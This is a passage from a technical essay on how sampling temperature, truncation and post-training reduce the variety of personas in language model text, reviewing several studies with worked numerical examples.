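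Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, gave models the profiles of real people from the Turkish part of the same survey. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was about half that of the human answers, and it stayed there at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.3. Özkan explains this by separating two sources of variance:

total variance = average variance within a persona + variance between the personas' averages

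On this account, temperature loosens the answers of each persona, but the missing variety lies between the personas, which answer too much alike.

Total variance can stay constant even when temperature changes how each persona answers. Suppose half of the personas say yes with probability 60% and the other half with probability 40%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes these probabilities to 69% and 31%. The variance within each persona falls from 0.240 to 0.213 and the variance between personas rises from 0.010 to 0.037, so the total remains 0.250. Each persona now answers more consistently, which can be detected by sampling the same persona repeatedly.

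In a separate experiment, Özkan had 40 such personas choose among the options in an everyday scenario. On average, 69% of them picked the most popular option. When the model was asked how the whole population would choose, it gave the top option only 36%. The stated distribution isn't a human baseline, and in the survey task such distributions were more spread out than the real answers. The comparison still shows that a model can describe more variety than its personas show when they answer one at a time.

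### Simulated clicks on websites

Website designers sometimes show people a picture of a page and ask where they would click first to complete a task. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) used GPT-4.1 to repeat twelve such studies, which had originally involved 3,431 people. Lowering either the temperature or the nucleus threshold from 1 to 0.2 caused no significant change in any measure of the clicks, but written answers to follow-up questions became slightly less diverse.

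This is weak evidence about sampling, because a single reply contained the click counts for an entire population. The sampler drew the digits of those counts rather than each participant's click. A model could output counts for a varied population at T = 0.2 for the same reason that it can reproduce a table of election results at that temperature.

Kuric and colleagues also simulated participants one at a time, each with its own age, education and personality profile, but only at T = 1 without truncation. On a scale where 0 means that everyone clicks the same element and 1 means that all elements are equally popular, the simulated participants scored 0.02 and real ones 0.61. The simulated participants used an average of 1.16 different elements per task, while real ones used 9. With so little variety at T = 1, a lower temperature could hardly have reduced it further.

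### Stories and slogans from newer models

In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, smartphone slogans, and unusual uses for everyday objects. They compared ideas rather than characters, but their design shows how far temperature can restore variety between runs in more recent models.

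Their measure starts from κ, the average similarity between two outputs for the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The diversity ratio is

ρ = (1 − κ for the model) / (1 − κ for people)

so a model with ρ = 1 is as varied as a group of people working independently. The table gives ρ at T = 1, followed by the gains from two changes. One is the move from the lowest to the highest temperature tested. The other keeps T = 1 but gives the model a range of personalities to write as, one for each combination of five traits set high or low.

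| Task and model | ρ at T = 1 | Gain from temperature | Gain from personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Stories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Uses, GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Uses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Uses, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Slogans, GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
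| Slogans, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Slogans, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

Diversity rose overall with temperature in all nine cases, though in three of them it didn't rise at every step. With GPT-5.4, slogans written in one default voice were nearly interchangeable, while slogans written in different personalities were almost as varied as human ones. The model could therefore produce that variety, but sampling from its default voice rarely did, even at T = 1.

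### Post-training as sharpening

Any variety missing at T = 1 without truncation is missing from the model itself. Che and colleagues give an example from another task, in which the prompt states a person's pronouns. For people who use "xe", LLaDA's own probabilities implied the wrong pronoun 96% of the time and the sampled text used the wrong one 95% of the time, so no choice of sampler would have helped much.

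Post-training is the obvious possible cause of reduced variety in assistants' characters. In the simplest account, it multiplies every logit by a constant c. Sampling from the post-trained model at T = 1 is then the same as sampling from the base model at T = 1/c, and raising the post-trained model's temperature to c would undo the change exactly.

Real post-training also has preferences about content. For two characters separated by a single decisive token, both effects fit the equation used for sampling:

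logit(b after training) = a + c · logit(b before training)

Sampling at temperature T then divides both a and c by T. The total slope relative to the base model is c/T, so the two kinds of sharpening multiply. Suppose a base model assigns 60% probability to a patient teacher and 40% to a sarcastic one, with a = 0. If c = 2, post-training raises the patient teacher's probability to 69%, and sampling at T = 0.5 raises it to 84%. Comparing samples with the post-trained model would attribute only the second increase, from 69% to 84%, to the sampler.

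A shift in a is much harder to reverse than a change in c. Suppose the sarcastic teacher starts at 30% and post-training lowers its log odds by 3, leaving it at 2%. Restoring it to 30% would take a temperature of about 4.5, far above the point where sentences stop making sense. Raising the temperature adds no information about what the base model preferred, which may be why it restores so little variety in post-trained models.

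Early evidence that post-training narrows the range of characters came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) asked three post-trained versions to write stories as people of different education, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Each version wrote 1,458 stories at T = 1. The newest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, often reused the same plots and names, such as Amara, Rachel and Mary, regardless of who the author was meant to be. The older versions did this less.

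Hamilton attributes this to excessive post-training, but the study can't establish the cause because it included no base model and the three versions differed in other ways. The evidence comes from topics found by clustering software and from a reading of individual stories, and each version generated only one story per prompt.

Users who compared GPT-3 models in early 2023 disagreed about how general the narrowing was. When prompting for a random number, some found no consistent difference in next-token entropy between the base model and its post-trained versions, and on one prompt the base model's distribution was the most concentrated. Others objected that token entropy was the wrong measure, since a model could vary its wording and still end every story with a wedding party. The entropy calculation in Example 1 supports this objection.

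### Persona collapse

A model can also fail to keep characters distinct even when the prompt describes them in detail. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this persona collapse. They had eight post-trained models answer a 44-question personality questionnaire as each of 1,144 invented people, described by 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. They compared the results with the answers of 2,058 real Americans.

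One measure, coverage, is the percentage of real people who have at least one simulated person within a small neighbourhood around their set of answers. Coverage ranged from 6% to 80%, and adding more simulated people, up to 1,100, barely improved it. MiniMax-M2-Her had the lowest coverage. Its answers were very varied but unlike those of real people. A high temperature could also produce answers that are varied but unrealistic.

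Free text showed especially clearly that wording can vary without the characters varying. Each simulated person wrote three self-introductions. For MiniMax-M2-Her, only 17% of the variation in style was between people, so three introductions by the same person differed almost as much as introductions by three different people. Qwen3-4B had the highest share between people, at 51%, but its introductions followed a rigid template.

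Xiao and colleagues also measured exaggeration. They compared simulated people whose profiles were high on a trait with those whose profiles were low on it, and divided the gap between the two averages by the spread within each group. This ratio, Cohen's d, reached 13.7 for Qwen3-32B. They call a value of 2 huge, by a standard that comes from comparing broad groups of people. Sorting real people by the trait itself gives a larger gap, with a d of about 4.1 between the top and bottom thirds if scores follow a bell curve. Qwen3-4B, at 4.2, would then show little exaggeration, while Qwen3-32B would show more than three times the human gap.

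Further training on role-play made the population narrower. Llama 3.1 8B covered 47% of the human neighbourhoods, while a version trained on characters from novels covered 16%. Collapse depends on the task as well as the model. The version trained on novels gave the middle answer to 84% of the personality questions, but it used a wider range of answers on moral questions than any other model.

These results don't isolate the sampler's effect. Xiao and colleagues left the temperature and truncation at each provider's default, which may be biased, and a low default would itself increase Cohen's d by reducing the spread within each group. They also tested no base models, because base models don't reliably follow instructions to play a role, so they didn't measure the effect of the original post-training. Under the persona selection model, we would expect some narrowing at that stage. Similar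 narrowing might also explain the separate endpoints of Ko and Geiping's debates.

### How much of the loss comes from the sampler

The experiment on stories, slogans and object uses is the best basis for estimating how much of the lost variety the sampler causes. Averaged over its nine cases, diversity was 0.52 below the human level at T = 1, and it rose by 0.13 from the lowest temperature to the highest. If the highest temperature was 1, the shortfall at the lowest was about 0.65, of which the sampler caused a fifth and the models' own predictions caused the rest. If the range extended above 1, the sampler's share was probably smaller. The share could be different for characters, since this experiment compared ideas.

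Results from simulated respondents suggest that the sampler accounts for a similar or smaller share of the missing variety. The results of persona prompting changed little between T = 0.6 and T = 1, and even without sharpening, nearly all the website participants simulated one at a time clicked the same element. I would therefore attribute most of the variety missing from current assistants to the models rather than the sampler, except under greedy decoding.

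The sampler has a larger effect when the model spreads its probability across several characters. In LLaDA without peeking, the slope of 1.80 at T = 0.5 would cut a character's share from 30% to 18%. If the model already gave that character only 1%, the sampler could remove at most that one percentage point. Post-training has often removed the alternatives already, which limits how much more variety low temperature can remove.

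Low temperature and truncation should reduce the variety of characters more in base models, since these begin with a wider range of plausible speakers, but none of these experiments tested a base model. A direct test would give a base model and its post-trained version the same story openings at several temperatures, label the narrator of each text, and fit a separate slope of narrator variety against temperature for each model. The slopes would measure the sampler's effect, and the difference in variety between the two models at T = 1 would measure the effect of post-training.

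## What unbiased sampling costs and how else variety can be kept

Unbiased sampling keeps each persona at the share the model gives it, but the software for running open models usually doesn't sample that way. La Rosa (2026) notes in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that the default temperature is 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 0.8 for llama.cpp, a popular program for running such models. The llama.cpp server also applies top-k, nucleus and min-p cutoffs unless the user changes them. Developers bias samplers on purpose because a model's probabilities are least reliable for unlikely tokens, and a long text gives the sampler many chances to draw one.

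### Bad tokens in a long text

Suppose that at every step the tokens that would spoil the text hold 0.5% of the probability. The chance that unbiased sampling draws at least one of them in 500 tokens is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ = 92%

If each token has a 0.5% chance of being a bad one, a 500-token text contains 2.5 bad tokens on average, and half of all such texts contain at least one by token 139. To keep the chance of any bad token in the text below 10%, the model would have to cut the risk at each step to 0.02%.

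A bad token is also evidence about the speaker. Suppose the model gives a weight of 1% to a careless writer, who misuses one word in ten, and 99% to a careful writer, who misuses one in 250. A single misused word raises the careless writer's weight to 20%, and a second immediately after it raises the weight to 86%. If ten clean words follow the first mistake instead, the weight falls back to 8%. Unbiased sampling can therefore also move a text away from its likely speaker, towards one who writes badly.

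The martingale result guarantees that careless writers produce 1% of sampled texts if the model assigns them a probability of 1%, but not that 1% is the right figure. If the model overrates bad tokens, unbiased sampling reproduces the error. Truncation removes most of these tokens, along with any equally rare markers of less probable speakers.

### Entropy that rises with length

One way to measure the problem is to compare how much a model's own text surprises it with how much human text does. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy-calibrated if the two averages are equal:

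average of −ln p(text) over the model's own texts = average of −ln p(text) over human texts

The left side is the model's entropy and the right side is its log loss. The model's text tends to be incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

The definition comes from Braverman and colleagues (2020), who found that the entropy of generated text began close to the log loss and rose as the text grew longer. They also proved a limit on the gap. As Cao and colleagues state it, if a model differs from the true distribution by a KL divergence of ε nats, its entropy at token t can differ from its log loss by at most ε + √(εt). With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.11 nats at the first token and 1.01 at the hundredth.

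Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on base models from four families, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text got longer, log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly, while the entropy of the models' own text rose.

In a mixture of speakers with fixed habits, entropy would fall instead, because predictions become more certain as the text identifies the speaker. In Example 1, it falls from 0.69 nats at the first token to 0.50 once one persona dominates. So the rise must have another cause, such as speakers who become less coherent as they go on, or a model that predicts poorly after text unlike anything in its training data. The rise seems to conflict with the roughly flat entropy that G. and Lindsey saw when a base model continued web text at T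 = 1, but the two experiments used different texts, and a slow rise is easy to miss in a short continuation.

Larger models hardly reduced the problem for ordinary prose. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law in model size to the gap between entropy and log loss, with exponents of about −0.05 for the two prose datasets and −0.3 for code. Doubling a model's size would therefore shrink the gap by about 3% for prose and 19% for code.

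They explain the difference with a simple model of derailment. A generator writes normally until it draws a token that appeared only once in its training data, and from then on it writes noise. If the token of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of drawing such a token after training on m tokens is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

For code, α was about 1.5, so ten times as much data would cut the chance by more than half. For prose, α was close to 1, so the exponent was almost zero and more data would barely cut the chance, because it keeps bringing in new words that appear only once. The predicted exponents were close to the measured ones, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

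In this account, each run derails suddenly, even though the average entropy across runs rises smoothly. Suppose normal text has an entropy of 2 nats per token, derailed text has 7, and the risk of derailing is 0.5% per token. After 100 tokens, 39% of runs have derailed and the average is about 4 nats, although each run is at either 2 or 7.

### Lower entropy without lost speakers

In experiments, Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature reduced entropy but raised log loss on human text. They treat log loss as a measure of diversity, because a model can keep it low only by giving some probability to everything people write. In Example 2, when a human uses the rare persona's marker, the log loss on that word is 3.2 nats at T = 1 and 6.4 nats at T = 0.5. With a nucleus threshold of 0.95, it is infinite because the sampler gives the word zero probability.

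Post-training had the same two effects. In the largest models, it reduced entropy to below the log loss. Such models can write long, coherent texts at T = 1 because training has already done much of the sharpening that a lower temperature would do.

In theory, a correction can lower entropy without raising log loss. Braverman and colleagues showed that the power distribution does this if its exponent is chosen well, but nobody can compute it exactly for real texts. Cao and colleagues prove that an approximation would also work:

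q(x) ∝ p(x)^(1+λ) · exp(−λ · H(x))

where H(x) is the entropy of everything that would follow token x. The first factor acts like a lower temperature, and the second penalises tokens that lead to unpredictable text. Fitting λ to human text ensures that log loss doesn't rise. The method isn't practical, because it needs a separate predictor of H for every token at every position. With 100,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, that makes 100 million predictors.

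Even a perfect version of the method could reduce a varied persona's share, because the theorem's guarantee covers only the average log loss. In the two-word version of the example with the essayist and the writer of form letters, λ = 0.1 reduces the essayist's share from 60% to 50%, while the equivalent temperature of 0.91 reduces it only to 55%. If essayists wrote 60% of texts after this prompt, a λ fitted to this prompt alone would be zero. But the method uses one λ for all prompts at a given position, so a correction that helps on other prompts would also apply to this one.

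### Models that tolerate a temperature of 1

La Rosa measured how much accuracy models lose under unbiased sampling on questions with a definite answer. The study tested 13 open post-trained models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on 50 grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 50 ten-option questions (MMLU-Pro), with three responses per question. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro without truncation for the six models that lost the most, followed by two that lost little.

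| Model | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 38% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40% | 33% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61% | 59% | 33% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 47% | 36% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 39% | 41% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 43% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63% | 65% | 60% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64% | 61% | 65% |

The first six lost between 17 and 38 points from T = 0.7 to T = 1.3, mostly above T = 1. The other seven models lost at most 10 points. La Rosa counts Llama 3.1 8B as the only model whose accuracy had already fallen at T = 1. Hermes 3 may belong with it, since its accuracy fell by just as much in this run, but it scored 43% at both temperatures in a repeat run. With 50 questions, differences of this size can easily be noise.

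At T = 1.3, the fragile models more often ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer, but they didn't give more wrong answers. In two published examples, Llama 3.1 8B begins a sensible solution, loses the thread partway through and continues with unrelated words until the limit, much like the generator in the derailment model. As that model predicts, it hit the limit more often on the task that needed longer responses. At T = 0.7, its responses typically took 212 tokens on the mathematics problems and 398 on the ten-option questions. At T = 1.3, it hit the limit in 51% of responses to the mathematics problems and 86% of responses to the ten-option questions. If the risk per token were the same in both tasks, the 51% rate would imply a rate of 74% on the ten-option questions.

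Truncation helped only where accuracy had fallen. At T = 1.3, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7% on MMLU-Pro without truncation (averaged over several compressed versions of the model), 16% with nucleus sampling at P = 0.95 and 40% with min-p at m = 0.05. For the six robust models that La Rosa tested with truncation, no method raised accuracy by more than 3.3 points at T = 0.7 or T = 1, and the statistical upper bound on the largest gain was 9 points.

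For a model that still performs well at T = 1, sharpening the sampler reduces the variety of speakers and has no measurable benefit on tasks like these. Unbiased sampling is the better default if that variety matters. But La Rosa tested neither base models nor open-ended writing, and unbiased sampling may do more harm in long texts. When Qwen3 8B wrote out a long chain of thought before answering, its accuracy on 25 MMLU-Pro questions fell from 56% at T = 0.7 to 46% at T = 1.3. Judging by their rising entropy, base models would probably degrade most under unbiased sampling, but they also have the widest range of speakers to preserve.

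### Higher temperature with min-p

When a model's text degrades at high temperatures, one option is to raise the temperature anyway and use min-p to remove the tokens that would derail it. Nguyen and colleagues report large gains from this on GSM8K at T = 1.5, where Mistral 7B scored 18% with min-p and under 1% with nucleus sampling. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 24.6% with min-p at T = 3 and 0.5% with nucleus sampling. Min-p kept the model producing answers at that temperature, but GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25% and the result doesn't show that the model was reasoning well.

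Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, dispute the claim that min-p improves quality and diversity. Nguyen and colleagues had asked people to rate stories, but their original analysis left out the ratings for sampling without truncation, a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with top-p sampling and sampling without truncation, on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Five of the 12 comparisons favoured min-p at the usual 5% level. After correction for multiple tests, only one still did, which was quality at T = 3 compared with no truncation.

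Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models on GSM8K, in both base and post-trained versions, at 31 temperatures. When every sampler had the same number of settings to choose from, min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the others. They concede that it may help at high temperatures, where every sampler produces worse text than at ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings and ran a second human study, which they say reinforces their findings, but Schaeffer and colleagues see that study as further evidence against min-p. La Rosa's results are consistent with both sides' data, since they show real gains that only recover what was lost at high temperature.

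The diversity ratings are more relevant than accuracy to the variety of characters. Each participant read three stories generated with the same settings and rated, on a scale of 1 to 10, how distinct they were from one another. With min-p at m = 0.05, the average was 7.74 at T = 1, 7.96 at T = 2 and 7.66 at T = 3, with standard errors of about 0.2. Without truncation, it was 7.66 at T = 1. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 added almost no variety that readers noticed.

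The combination doesn't restore the model's own persona proportions either. In Example 2, the rare persona R should appear in 5% of runs. With T = 2 and m = 0.1, if the software applies temperature first, R's marker becomes probable enough to pass the cutoff, and R appears in 17% of runs. If the software truncates first, as llama.cpp does by default, R never appears.

Other truncation rules would mainly change which speakers are removed. In *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020) found that top-k, nucleus sampling and low temperature gave similar quality when each was tuned to the same diversity. They used a small GPT-2 model and measured diversity by wording. A rule that removed tokens at random, but always kept the most probable one, did about as well. If that rule removed each of the other tokens half the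 time, R would appear in 2.5% of runs in Example 2, whereas a nucleus threshold of 0.95 excludes R completely. Samplers of similar quality can therefore differ greatly in which speakers they exclude.

Ding and colleagues designed min-k so that temperature doesn't affect its shortlist, which would remove the dependence on the order of operations. Such a shortlist can still exclude a speaker, though, if that speaker's markers fall below the cutoff.

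### Changing the temperature by position

A single temperature treats every token alike, although a wrong digit can ruin a solution and a different adjective usually can't. Troshin and colleagues therefore switch to greedy decoding only where sampling is risky. They define the risk at a given point as

R(greedy) − average of R(sampled token, then greedy)

where R is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In their shopping problem, "20" led to the right total and "30" to a wrong one. If the model gave them probabilities of, say, 0.68 and 0.32, the risk would be 0.32 at T = 1 and 0.41 at T = 2.

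Computing this during generation would be too slow, because each candidate token needs its own completed solution. Troshin and colleagues instead computed it in advance for a set of training problems and trained a small classifier to predict risk from the model's internal activity. The method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and variety than min-p alone with Llama 3.1 8B on three mathematics benchmarks. The advantage was small at T = 0.5 and below and grew at higher temperatures. La Rosa found that this model was among the most fragile, so the gains may be smaller for other models.

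This approach could preserve most markers of style, because they rarely affect whether an answer is correct. But it would remove speakers who are characteristically wrong. In a simulated class of pupils, for example, the weak ones would start to get everything right. Questions about character also can't be used to train the classifier, because they have no correct answer.

Another schedule would suit personas better: sample at T = 1 until the speaker is settled, then lower the temperature. In Example 1, settling the speaker takes 6.6 tokens on average, and A keeps its original 60% of runs. Weak markers make the stretch at T = 1 much longer. If A writes x 55% of the time and B 45%, it lasts about 200 tokens, and a 0.5% risk of a bad token at each step gives a 63% chance of at least one. Lowering the temperature afterwards would also suppress any persona that becomes apparent only late.

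### Drawing the speaker first

The most direct way to preserve the shares is to choose the speaker before generating the text, as the gender study did by inserting a pronoun. A prompt can also specify a whole character. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, used this approach to simulate survey respondents. They prompted base models with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 life stories. One narrator, now in their sixties, recalls a poor rural childhood and a mother who would spend the narrator's whole allowance on red roses.

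The base models matter because, in the researchers' experience, post-trained models gave short, vague and evasive answers to this prompt. Moon and colleagues sampled the stories at T = 1.0, so temperature didn't shift the mix toward the likelier narrators. The mix would be fully unbiased only if the software also applied no top-k or nucleus cutoff.

A base model's mix of narrators still differs from a country's population, so the method adds a matching step. The model answers demographic questions several times as each narrator, which gives a probability for each trait, such as an age group or gender. The weight of a match between a narrator and a real survey respondent is the product of the narrator's probabilities for that respondent's traits. If a narrator is a woman with probability 0.8 and over 60 with probability 0.5, the weight for a woman over 60 is 0.4. An algorithm then picks the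 matches with the highest total weight. In three Pew Research Center surveys, the stories brought the simulated answers up to 18% closer to the real distribution than earlier ways of describing respondents in a prompt did.

Matching can correct a distorted mix as long as every kind of speaker is present. Suppose 5% of 2,000 respondents resemble the rare persona R from Example 2, so the survey needs 100 such narrators. If sampling at T = 0.7 had reduced R from 5% to 1.2% of the 10,000 stories, there would still be 120 to choose from. But if a nucleus threshold had excluded R, there would be none to match. Matching also corrects only the traits it uses, so matching on age would still leave every age group too cheerful if the sampler favoured cheerful narrators.

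Unbiased sampling also produces occasional bad tokens here. If each token has a 0.5% chance of being bad, 92% of 500-token stories will contain at least one. Discarding those stories would again favor some narrators over others. If half the narrators produce bad tokens 0.3% of the time and the other half 0.5% of the time, the first group would make up 73% of the remaining stories.

Once the prompt fixes the speaker, any decoding method preserves each speaker's chosen share, as long as the model stays in character. The table shows the effect of several remedies on Example 1, where the model gives A a 60% probability and A writes x 80% of the time.

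| Method | Runs that A wins | Share of x once A dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased (T = 1) | 60% | 80% |
| T = 1.5 with min-p, m = 0.1 | 58% | 72% |
| T = 0.5 | 65% | 94% |
| T = 1 until one persona reaches 99%, then T = 0.5 | 60% | 94% |
| Speaker drawn first, then T = 0.5 | 60% | 94% |
| Speaker drawn first, then greedy | 60% | 100% |

Drawing the speaker first restores the 60%, but A still overuses x as much as before.

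In a survey, this exaggeration can distort the totals even when the mix of respondents is perfect. Suppose 60% of the simulated people would say yes with probability 0.6, and the other 40% with probability 0.2. The true share of yes answers is 44%, but greedy decoding gives 60%, because everyone in the first group says yes and everyone in the second says no. To avoid this, researchers would have to sample the answers at T = 1 too, or read the probabilities of the answer options directly from the model.
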